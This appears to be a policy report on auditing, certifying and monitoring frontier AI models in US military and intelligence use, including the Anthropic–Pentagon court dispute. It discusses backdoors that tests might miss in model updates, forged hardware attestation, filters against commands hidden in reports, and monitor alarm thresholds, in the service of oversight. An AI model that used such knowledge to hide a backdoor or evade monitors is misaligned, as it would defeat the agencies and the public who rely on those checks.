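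Auditing the agency is harder than auditing the developer because clearance for one secret program doesn't give an auditor access to others, and an audit at AAL-2 assumes that the areas sampled resemble the rest. Suppose an agency logs 2,000 uses of a model in a month (the figures are invented). If the auditor draws 60 at random and finds no breach of the contract, she can use the 3/*n* rule from testing to put the breach rate below about 5 percent, or 100 uses. She can't conclude anything about the other 1,940 if the agency chooses the 60. An official with access to every program could draw the random sample for her and hand over only those files.

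A random sample of the log can't reveal work that was never logged. Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking a developer's computing power to find training runs it hasn't disclosed, and an auditor could adapt this to an agency. If the agency's servers processed 50 million pages and the log accounts for 40 million, a fifth of the work has no record.

The auditor will also have trouble interpreting a refusal. The paper recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds material without adequate justification. But an agency can nearly always cite secrecy. The auditor can't judge whether that justification is adequate without seeing the material, but she can at least record in her report that she asked for it.

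An auditor who is given access may have more transcripts than people can read, as METR did. She would then need an AI tool approved for the agency's classified network to read them, and the only approved tool may be the model she is auditing.

### Four possible auditors

No existing body scores well on access, skill, independence and freedom to publish all at once.

| Auditor | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to publish |
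|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm with security clearances | Whatever the contract allows | Strong on models and company security | Weak if the supplier or the agency chooses and pays it | Only what its client and the secrecy rules permit |
| State testing institute, such as CAISI | Good for models it receives; voluntary for company records | Strong on testing, less practiced at investigating conduct | Separate from the supplier, but part of the same government as the agency | Good for unclassified results |
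| Inspector general | A legal right to the agency's records, and power to subpoena a supplier's documents | Strong on investigation; would probably need to hire AI specialists | Separate from the office that buys the model, but inside the agency | Reports to Congress and often publishes redacted versions |
| Standing independent board | As broad as its statute makes it | Depends on budget and recruitment | Potentially the strongest, if members are hard to remove | The statute can require it to publish |

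An inspector general investigates waste and misconduct inside a department but is not fully independent. The law lets the defense secretary stop an audit by the Defense Department's inspector general on national security grounds, although Congress must then get a report. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed that inspector general along with more than a dozen others.

A board can be fragile too. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board studied the secret phone-records program and published a detailed report on it in January 2014, which is more or less what an AI board would have to do. In January 2025 the president removed three of its members and left it without a quorum. (Congress has also created an outside safety board for defense nuclear sites.)

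For the next few years the best choice is probably an inspector general who hires cleared specialists from private firms and sends the model to CAISI for testing. The inspector general already has a right to the records, which a private firm can't buy, and can hire the technical skill the office lacks. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, partly because governments struggle to keep experts and partly to avoid giving one institution too much power over AI. This arrangement still uses private experts, though it puts more trust in the state than they would. A board with a firm statute would be better, but Congress would have to create it.

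The government has good reasons to object to any of these auditors, because every extra person who reads the files might leak them, and an audit report that collects a model's weaknesses in one place is a valuable target for spies. Using a small team that works on the agency's premises reduces these risks but doesn't remove them.

The other objection is delay. An AAL-2 audit takes months, far longer than Hegseth's 30-day target for putting new models into service. An agency could avoid most of this delay by auditing the company on a schedule instead of starting again with each model. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining matters that change slowly, such as governance and security, once or twice a year, with separate reviews after a release or a serious incident. A new version would then need only a check of what had changed.

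### Who pays, and who wants a good result

A developer that hires its own auditor can influence her without offering a bribe. Brundage and colleagues want her fee not to depend on her findings, but they add that this isn't enough, since she may still expect a favorable report to bring in next year's work. They cite the accounting scandals that brought down Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. A firm that audited six frontier developers for equal fees and had no other clients would get about 17 percent from each, and there are few other frontier developers it could add.

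An auditor can depend on developers without being paid by them. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its analysis, although it accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000. But it relies on companies choosing to give it access. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

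For government models, the agency could add the cost to the contract price and let the inspector general choose the auditor. A $1 million audit would be 0.5% of a contract that reached its $200 million ceiling, but about half of what the department first committed to OpenAI, so it makes sense for agencies to share one audit of each supplier.

Letting the state choose instead of the developer creates a different problem, because the state is also the customer. An office that needs a model next month doesn't want an audit to find the model unfit.

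A buyer that audits its supplier can also be biased against it. If the department had been Anthropic's auditor in early 2026, with the power to read the company's internal messages, it could have used the audit to punish the company for keeping its two limits. So a supplier has as much reason as the public to want an auditor who doesn't work for the buyer.

### What current rules require

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must be audited every year from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

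The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law's safety-planning rules, including its own published plan for managing catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. If a misread report led sailors to board an innocent ship, the harm would fall far below that threshold.

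The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, entitles the auditor to all the materials she reasonably needs, but lets the developer make her read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It can't tie her fee to the result, but she may still be lenient in order to be hired again.

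The Senate text contains no general exemption for models made for the government. It counts the computing power used for both original training and later tuning, so a tuned government version would be covered if the total was large enough. But it excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from what counts as catastrophic risk, and it applies only to nongovernmental developers. The developer may also redact published documents to protect national security. The audit can therefore cover a company's work on a government version, but not the agency's lawful use of it or a model the agency trains itself. A state law also cannot give the auditor a federal security clearance.

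The penalties are modest. Latham & Watkins put the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An AAL-2 audit might cost as much as the fine for a first violation.

Latham & Watkins noted that California had no comparable mandate when Illinois acted. In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let developers seek voluntary certification from state-approved private bodies. The certificate would have covered a government version only if the developer submitted that version. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state, but enrollment alone would not have required any audits.

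Six technology companies signed the White House Accord of September 29, 2026, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so it gives an auditor no right to see a government version.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. An embedded evaluator might see how a company tunes a model for the military, if the company allows it. But the evaluator, like Anthropic itself, couldn't observe Claude Gov on the classified network. Auditing the agency's conduct would require a contract term or a federal statute.

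### A report in two parts

The auditor should write a classified report and a public one from the same evidence. The classified report would contain error rates for each language, security flaws, the programs that use the model and the details of any breach. It would go to the head of the agency, the inspector general and the responsible committees of Congress. Cleared staff at the supplier would get the sections they need to fix the model.

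She should write the public part herself. The agency could strike out classified facts but not change her conclusions, and she would state whether the deletions had removed anything important, as METR did. The public part can usually include the following without helping an enemy:

- who carried out the audit, who chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest
- the supplier, if its contract is already public, and the general kind of work the model does
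- how long the audit took, what kinds of records the auditors read, and the assurance level they reached
- whether the version in service matches the version that testers examined
- how many breaches of the contract's limits the auditors confirmed, given as a range if the exact number would reveal how much the agency uses the model
- how many requests for access the agency refused, and which conclusions those refusals weaken
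- whether the agency and the supplier have fixed the problems that the previous audit found

Each of these describes how well people did their jobs. The public part should leave out anything that would help someone get a false report past the model, such as the language it reads worst or the phrases that trigger a filter. In some programs even the existence of the AI system is secret, so the auditor would have to include it in an agency-wide total.

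For the shipping model, with invented findings, the main paragraph might read:

> The auditors worked for four months and reached moderate assurance. They checked a random 60 of the 2,000 logged uses and found one that broke the contract's limits. The agency has stopped that use. The version in service is the one testers examined. The agency refused access to one program, which these findings do not cover. The agency removed classified details from this summary, but none that would change the conclusions.

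## Certifying the deployed version and monitoring its use

To confirm that the version in service is the one testers examined, an auditor needs a record of exactly what they examined. The approvals Anthropic held before the dispute don't provide that record, because they mainly concern the security of the company and of the computers that run its model.

### What existing approvals establish

A facility clearance is a judgment about a company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon office that vets contractors, spent 18 months on Anthropic's, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The vetting covers who owns and controls the firm, whether its senior managers can hold clearances, and how it would protect classified material. An investigator could complete it without querying Anthropic's model, Claude.

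The June 2025 approvals cover the security of Claude's hosting, not the model's accuracy. The General Services Administration and the Defense Department authorized Claude for FedRAMP High, a set of roughly 400 security controls on matters such as encryption, staff access and backups. They also authorized it for Impact Levels 4 and 5, which are for unclassified information. The department's impact levels for cloud services require stricter protection for more sensitive data. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, from an advocacy group for special operations forces, reports that the classified AI programs announced in May 2026 will get approval for levels 6 and 7.

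The authorization to operate comes closest to a judgment about a model's behavior, since the official who signs it may consider any risk, but most of the controls she reviews concern accounts, servers and networks. In his January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth listed authorizations, testing and certification among the "blockers" that the Department of War must eliminate. He also called for rapid reciprocity, under which one office accepts another's authorization. This avoids needless repetition when two offices use the same server. But an official who accepted the risk of using a model to draft summaries has not considered the risks of another office using it to choose which ships to board.

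These approvals matter for behavior only because the security controls make it much harder for a spy to alter the weights after testing, which would make the test results worthless. But the approvals could not resolve Emil Michael's worry about hidden biases and backdoors, which he raised less than nine months after his own department had approved the service.

Certifying behavior requires a standard. In June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's policy, National Security Memorandum 25. The new memorandum gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, including "conformity verification." These methods could become the basis for a certificate, but the public may never see them because the president asked for publication only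 "where appropriate."

### What a certificate should name

A useful certificate would cover a complete working system for stated purposes. The table shows one for the shipping model, with invented entries.

| What the certificate names | Entry for the shipping model | What ends or suspends it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The fingerprint of one weights file | Any change to the file, including compression to fit a smaller computer |
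| Instructions and safeguards | The standing instructions, and a filter for commands hidden in reports | New instructions, a new filter or a less sensitive alarm setting |
| Tools | Search of the report archive; no email and no command line | The addition of any tool |
| Permitted missions | Draft summaries for analysts who also read the original | Use of a summary alone to choose a ship to board |
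| Test evidence | 3,000 trials without an invented port or cargo; no tests on Farsi or scanned documents | Untested kinds of report exceed 2 percent of the work, or errors exceed the certified rate |
| Expiry | 12 months after issue | The date passes without a renewal |

For a model connected to weapons, the certificate should also give the date of the policy it assumes. NSPM-11 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, so a certificate that cited only "the directive" would soon be ambiguous.

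The right-hand column follows an idea from Brundage and colleagues, who want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an assumption fails. Applying this literally to a military system could be dangerous, because a certificate might lapse in the middle of an operation. Because a private certifier is a commercial entity, it might also conflict with NSPM-11, which directs agencies to ensure that no commercial entity can disable an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

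When certification lapses, the system should notify the authorizing official and keep running. The official could return to the previous certified version, which the agency should keep on the network for this purpose, or continue with the current one for up to 30 days and record the reasons.

The list of permitted missions will cause the most argument. It only describes which uses the evidence covers, and the official could still authorize a use outside it, knowing that nobody has tested the model for that job. But an agency buys a general-purpose model because it doesn't know every use in advance, and officers will suspect that the list is really a usage policy.

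### Fingerprints, signatures and attestation

Ordinary cryptography can tie the certificate to a model on an isolated network, and none of the steps needs an internet connection.

1. The testers run the weights file through a hash function such as SHA-256, a public US standard that turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. At one gigabyte a second, a one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes. The testers also fingerprint the filter, the standing instructions and the tool settings.
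2. The certifier puts the fingerprints in a record with the permitted missions and the expiry date, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the certifier signed the record and that nobody has edited it since.
3. Staff carry the files and the signed record into the classified network on approved media. A computer there calculates the fingerprints again and rejects any file that doesn't match.
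4. Each time the server starts, a security chip records fingerprints of the software as it loads, up to the program that opens the weights. That program then fingerprints the weights themselves.
5. A checking computer on the same network sends the server a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with the recorded fingerprints, using a key that the manufacturer built in. This is hardware attestation. The random number stops anyone from replaying yesterday's good answer.

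The checking computer then compares the result with the certifier's record. It also needs an up-to-date list of chips whose keys have leaked, and staff have to bring that list in by hand.

Because nobody can reconstruct the weights from a fingerprint, a supplier can give it to an inspector without revealing the model. Fingerprints would also have answered one complaint in Michael's memorandum. He described a risk of "drift," in which Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. If Friday's fingerprint matches Monday's, nobody has changed a single weight. (The model may still do worse on Friday, because the reports have changed.)

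The same mechanism would enforce NSPM-11's requirement that suppliers not alter a model without government approval, because the server would load only files with a government signature. This is harder to apply to OpenAI's arrangement, because OpenAI says it updates its classifiers itself, and every update changes a fingerprint. Requiring a government signature for each update would slow OpenAI's response to new kinds of attack, but without that requirement the certified safeguards could change without government approval. As a compromise, a government engineer could be on call to sign urgent updates, which would then be fully tested afterwards.

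These checks show which model is running but not whether it behaves well, because a model with a backdoor also has a valid fingerprint.

Attestation by the chips is not perfectly reliable either. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack on server memory using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They extracted secret keys from systems with Intel and AMD protections and could forge attestation reports. The attack requires physical access to the server. Few outsiders have that access on a classified network, but the agency does, so attestation protects an agency from a dishonest supplier better than it protects an inspector from a dishonest agency. Attestation also covers only the servers that someone thought to check, so an inspector has to visit the site to find out whether there are others.

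### Renewal at the pace of new releases

The top-ranked model on research organization Epoch AI's capabilities index changes after a median of about seven weeks. If an agency put every new top model through a 12-week review, its users would always have the model that ranked first 12 weeks earlier, about 1.7 changes behind (12 ÷ 7). The agency would usually have one or two reviews in progress at once.

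An agency with only one review team would do worse. Even if the team always chose a model released that week, the model would be 12 weeks old when it entered service and 24 weeks old when its replacement arrived. Its average age in use would be 18 weeks, long enough for the lead to change about 2.6 times.

A 12-week review would miss Hegseth's target of 30 days from public release by 54 days. He made the target a "primary procurement criterion" for future purchases, so a supplier that can't meet it may lose the sale.

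How much the delay matters depends on the job. Seven weeks is a median, so some leading models stay ahead much longer, and a new leader may be only slightly better than the last. An analyst who summarizes shipping reports might never notice the difference, but a unit defending a network against an enemy who already has the newest model probably would.

Fully reviewing every release also takes a lot of staff time. Suppose, for illustration, that five suppliers each release four versions a year and that one team needs 12 weeks to review each version. The 20 reviews would take 240 team-weeks, or five teams working 48 weeks a year. The alternative is to base the scope of each review on what changed in the release.

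| What has changed | What testers repeat | Weeks per review | Releases a year | Team-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or instructions, with the same weights | Hostile inputs and requests the model should refuse | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Weights, from a known supplier, with the same tools and missions | The whole test set, plus subjects that any tuning did not cover | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Supplier, tools or a move to riskier missions | Everything | 12 | 4 | 48 |

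This comes to 84 team-weeks, which two teams could manage.

The weakness is that testers can't easily tell how large a change is. Changing one weight alters the fingerprint as visibly as retraining the whole model, and even narrow tuning can have side effects. The agency would have to rely partly on the supplier's account of its training, which an auditor could usefully check.

Shorter reviews also produce less evidence. At five minutes a summary, two people can grade about 3,000 in three weeks, enough to test for a limit of one error in 1,000. Testing for a limit of one in 10,000 in the same time would take about 21 graders. The agency can't count error-free trials of the previous version, because the new one may fail differently.

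Scaled review still seems the better choice, with a provisional certificate to meet the department's target. Within 30 days, staff could use a new version for drafting and summarizing, with a person checking the results, while operational uses would wait for the longer review. This would satisfy Hegseth for most of the department's staff, but not for the fighting units he cares about most. It could also fail because people with access to a better model will use it for everything, so the software should withhold the tools for operational work until the version has its full certificate.

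A certification rule that existed only in department policy might not last long, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive it.

### What to record, and who should read it

For each use, the agency should log the time, the user's unit, the model's fingerprint, the type of mission, the documents the model read, the tools it called and its answer. If the model took an action, the log should also include who approved it. Each entry should contain a fingerprint of the one before, so that the fingerprints no longer match if someone deletes or edits an old entry. The text of prompts from a secret program can stay inside that program, while the other fields go to a central log.

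The department already plans to collect some of this information. Hegseth ordered metrics on usage and "mission impact" and said future funding decisions would rest mainly on them. A unit whose budget depends on heavy use has much more reason to log its successes than its failures, so someone outside the unit should record the failures.

Anthropic could not see the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor recorded, so only the government side could act on them. The usefulness of such scores depends largely on the threshold at which the agency sets the alarm. In a hypothetical agency whose staff enter 50,000 prompts a day, an alarm that flags 0.2 percent of them would produce 100 alerts. At five minutes each, these would take one reader about eight hours to review. A lower threshold that flagged 2 percent would require ten readers. With fewer, alerts would pile up, and the lower threshold might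 catch less than the higher one.

Under its stated arrangement, OpenAI uses its own classifiers and cleared staff, which adds reviewers from outside the chain of command. The company's engineers and safety researchers may recognize a model failure that an officer would take for an odd answer. But they work for the seller, and an employee who sees a breach on a classified network can't describe it to uncleared colleagues. The remedy OpenAI mentions is terminating the contract, which would be drastic for a small breach. Its classifiers may also lack the context they need, such as whether a judge has approved a request to search 40 names.

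Anthropic's lack of access helped it answer the sabotage charge in the district court. A supplier with OpenAI's level of access would find the charge harder to answer, which is awkward because the same access makes a supplier useful as a monitor.

A better division of the work would send the flagged prompts to a government team outside the unit that wrote them. That team would pass technical failures to the supplier's cleared staff and refer possible breaches of the contract's limits to the inspector general.

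### When to report an incident

NSPM-11 defines AI incident response as preparing for, detecting, analyzing, fixing and recovering from degraded performance or the loss or spillage of data. The definition includes accidents as well as attacks, but it covers only systems that go wrong. If an officer used a model for a forbidden search of Americans' purchased records and the model worked properly, that would not be an AI incident. Intelligence units have a separate duty to report questionable intelligence activities, but a breach of contract is not necessarily one. The memorandum also called for a policy on governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, within 90 days. That policy would be the natural place to require reports of such misuse.

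For the shipping model, four events should trigger a report:

- If a fingerprint does not match the certificate, the checking computer alerts the authorizing official at once.
- If the model tries to use a tool or reach a system outside its permissions, the software blocks it and the security team hears the same day.
- If errors exceed the certified rate, the agency tells the certifier within a week.
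- If a reviewer confirms a breach of the contract's limits, the inspector general hears at once and the responsible committees of Congress within seven days.

The third trigger needs a numerical threshold, because even a model that meets its limit will make more errors in some weeks than in others. An office that processes 2,000 reports a day, with a certified rate of one invented port or cargo in 1,000, should expect up to 14 such errors in a seven-day week. If the agency reports any week with 25 or more, a model exactly at its limit will set off a false alarm about once every four years. (This uses the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events.) If the error rate doubles, the expected number rises to 28, and the trigger has about a three-in-four chance of catching the change in the first week. The trigger works only if analysts notice the errors, and a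 steady fall in reported errors may just mean that people have stopped reading the originals.

The fingerprint lets the certifier use a report to warn every other office that runs the same version. Suppliers could also learn from one another's failures. OpenAI says the Defense Department plans a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and the department's own policy and operations staff. The group could agree on a common form for reporting technical failures, but breaches by the agency should be reported to overseers instead.

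### The overseers' present capacity

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is formally a natural choice to review records about surveillance, but in April 2026 it had only one member, who had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board still issues staff reports under rules for periods without a quorum. One of these supported Section 702, a power to collect foreigners' communications, and Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of surveillance, told people not to "fall for it." With only one member, the board has no one else to write a dissent, though Wyden's objection doesn't show that the report is wrong.

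Two of the Democrats the president removed are still challenging their dismissal. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, reported on November 17 that their lawyer had argued before a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington that Congress signaled the board's independence by moving it out of the Executive Office of the President and deleting a clause from its statute. Even a full board would be the wrong body to review most military records, because its remit is counterterrorism.

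Congressional committees have more power, including control of the budget, but the Pentagon already sends Congress more than 1,400 reports a year, according to TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'*. Officials have encouraged staff to draft these reports with GenAI.mil. This is sensible for routine paperwork, but a model should not be used to draft reports on its own failures. Another long annual report would probably go unread, so the committees would do better with a single page of counts in the same format each quarter, plus an immediate notice of any confirmed breach.

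The Defense Department's inspector general has the strongest claim to the full records and some experience with them. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) opened a check on recommendations from five earlier reports. Two are about quantum technology, and the other three cover the intelligence agencies' use of language technology, the AI office's governance and purchasing, and the use of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The language technology and Maven reports are classified, so the office clearly can examine AI inside secret programs. But the oldest report dates from August 2023, and some of its recommendations were still open 34 months later. At one change every seven weeks, the leading model would have changed about 21 times in that period. The office is therefore much better suited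 to reviewing the logs yearly than to handling daily alerts.

Inspectors general across the government are also losing capacity. Those in 11 Cabinet departments issued fewer audit reports in the first half of fiscal 2026 than they averaged from 2020 to 2024, and five published at least 30 percent fewer, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished*. Piper calculates in *Weakening the watchdogs* that the president's 2027 budget would cut funding for Cabinet inspectors general by 12 percent on average. These figures are government-wide, and the Defense Department's inspector general may be doing better or worse.

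Inspectors general may also lack independence. Government Executive (2026) reported that by the spring of 2026 the Senate had confirmed only eight of Trump's nominees for inspector general, and that most of the eight had worked in one of his administrations. In *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, CREW, an advocacy group critical of the administration, questioned the qualifications or impartiality of nominees including Chris Fox, now inspector general for the intelligence agencies. A former appointee may still investigate well, but an agency shouldn't design its reporting on the assumption that every office has a permanent and independent head. When a breach is confirmed, the system should notify the inspector general and the senior members of both parties on the responsible committees at the same time, so that a vacancy in one office can't delay the notice.

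## When the government and the supplier cannot agree

An agency and its supplier can end up in a dispute without a confirmed breach, as the Defense Department and Anthropic did over the terms of their next contract. Less than two weeks after Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum, he had excluded it from defense work under two statutes, and the company had sued in two courts.

### From contract talks to court

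The talks that began in autumn 2025 stalled over the two limits Anthropic would not give up, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Between December 4 and March 4, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael traded emails and draft contract language, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that these private talks stayed respectful. The two sides were sharper in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, and news reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

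Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to all lawful uses. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private production for national defense, to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. Amodei replied in a public statement on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

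President Trump posted his response at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 73 minutes before the deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, gave the department and some others six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic," even for work unrelated to defense. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on USAi, its AI service for federal staff, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

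Michael wrote his memorandum afterwards, on Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the designations on March 3, and Anthropic received two notices on March 4, one under each statute. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that it did not receive one formal determination until March 19, after it had sued.

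Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9. In the district court in California, it challenged one designation and the president's and Hegseth's posts. In the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), it challenged the other designation. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked all the measures challenged in her court. In her ruling, published online as *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she noted that the president's ban would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and that Hegseth's boycott would disqualify a defense contractor that used Claude for a customer-service chatbot.

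The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But it agreed to hear the case quickly, on May 19. Lin issued her final ruling for Anthropic on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on September 25.

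### The case against Anthropic

Michael's four-page memorandum is the only analysis behind the designation that Lin reviewed. He wrote that the risk had grown from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat. He said Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law, then claimed an approval role in operations, used the talks for its own publicity, and questioned a use of its model during active military operations. He argued that a company that behaved this way might interfere with the department's systems if it thought someone had crossed its red lines.

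The table compares his specific concerns with the evidence in the California case.

| Michael's concern | Evidence before the court | The government's later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation | Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a deployed model | Real-time access was not its "true concern" |
| Claude could drift as Anthropic adds new data | A deployed model does not change; Anthropic has to train a replacement | The danger lies in future versions |
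| The model could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The department and its cloud providers test each version before use | Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, but Anthropic might poison an update |
| The department can no longer trust Anthropic | Two years of work under the same limits, with security clearance and praise | Trust is the main ground for the designation |

The government quickly dropped its most alarming claim. On March 17, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained how its deployed models work, he submitted a second declaration that discussed only updates. Lin treated the change as a sign that officials had chosen the punishment first and looked for reasons later.

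The concern about updates deserves more serious consideration than the claim it replaced. A developer could train a backdoor into the next version of a model, and ordinary tests might miss it. But a company planning this would have good reason to accept the department's terms and avoid attention. The government's own lawyers wrote that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever rights the contract gave the department. If so, signing the contract on February 27 would not have made Claude any safer, and an open refusal is very little evidence about the chance of sabotage.

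The department could fairly draw the milder conclusion that a company with strong views about surveillance may openly train its next model to refuse surveillance work. That would be a good reason to buy another model. Testers can also find this kind of change by giving the model the work the department wants done.

Michael was also an odd choice to assess the risk, because he was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. A negotiator learns a lot about the other side's conduct but is poorly placed to judge whether its stubbornness makes it dangerous. The department's rules assign this task to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that reorganizations in 2025 had moved AI assessments to his office, but Lin found no change to the rule.

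### Why the courts disagreed

The two statutes define a supply-chain risk differently. Lin's case concerned 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems (Mayer Brown, 2026). That law defines the risk as one that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. The D.C. Circuit had to apply 41 U.S.C. 4713, a 2018 law that covers information technology more broadly. It refers to "any person" instead of "an adversary," and its list of harmful acts includes "otherwise manipulate."

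Congress passed the older law after a foreign intelligence service got malware into classified networks on a USB drive, according to Lawfare. Lin concluded that the law deals with covert attacks and hacking, so it does not cover a supplier's openly stated position on contract terms. She also found that the department had skipped a required step. Before using the law, a secretary must consider less intrusive measures and tell Congress why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, in which he discussed no alternatives.

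Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao in the D.C. Circuit, read the newer law more literally. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control," according to the rehearing petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, the majority reasoned, the department could reasonably fear that the company would design a model to refuse work the department considered authorized and necessary. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions," but they held that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why," as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press story.

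Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits does not pose the kind of risk the statute covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary has her arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition. Somebody seems to have dropped a "not".)

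Both readings have support in the text. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often interpret a general word by the words around it, which supports Henderson's reading. Katsas can point out that Congress had the narrower 2011 wording available and chose broader words in 2018. The majority's factual argument is weaker. In a passage quoted by Reuters, it warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly." A model can refuse a task mid-operation because of its training, but Anthropic cannot shut one down, and the two limits in dispute were promises in a contract.

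The majority's definition would also cover almost every other supplier. OpenAI says it runs its own filters on the department's classified service and can update them while the service is in use. That is a clearer case of operating and controlling a model than anything Anthropic could do with Claude Gov. If this is enough to create a supply-chain risk, the secretary can choose which suppliers to designate, although the statute still requires him to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* argued that the wider act shows Congress preferred reducing risks to banning suppliers outright.

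The wording of the statutes explains only part of the disagreement. Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She cited the posts attacking the company's "arrogance" and ideology, and noted that the penalties came the day after Amodei's statement. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had worked under the same limits for two years without calling them a security risk. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, but it rejected the retaliation claim over a designation that Hegseth made the same day in response to the same refusal.

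The courts also disagreed on whether Anthropic should have had a chance to reply beforehand. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own August 18 decision in a case brought by the Chinese company Hesai. The court held there that the department should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a Chinese military company, and would not presume that a reply would have made no difference. Five weeks later, the majority in Anthropic's case excused the missing steps because they "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. It is hard to see why a Chinese company should get more warning than an American one, particularly as the department had misunderstood how Anthropic's models work and a reply could have corrected the mistake.

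Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor," according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Anthropic also claimed that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own due process decisions, probably meaning *Hesai*. On November 18 the government responded that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek. This is hard to accept because the majority's definition covers so many suppliers. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are too few to support a firm forecast.

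Even a win on procedure might not help Anthropic much in practice. In *Hesai*, the court sent the matter back to the department but left the label in place in the meantime.

### What each ruling leaves in force

In California, Lin struck down both Hegseth's boycott and the designation under section 3252, and barred agencies from carrying out the president's ban. She rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the department free to end its contracts and buy other models.

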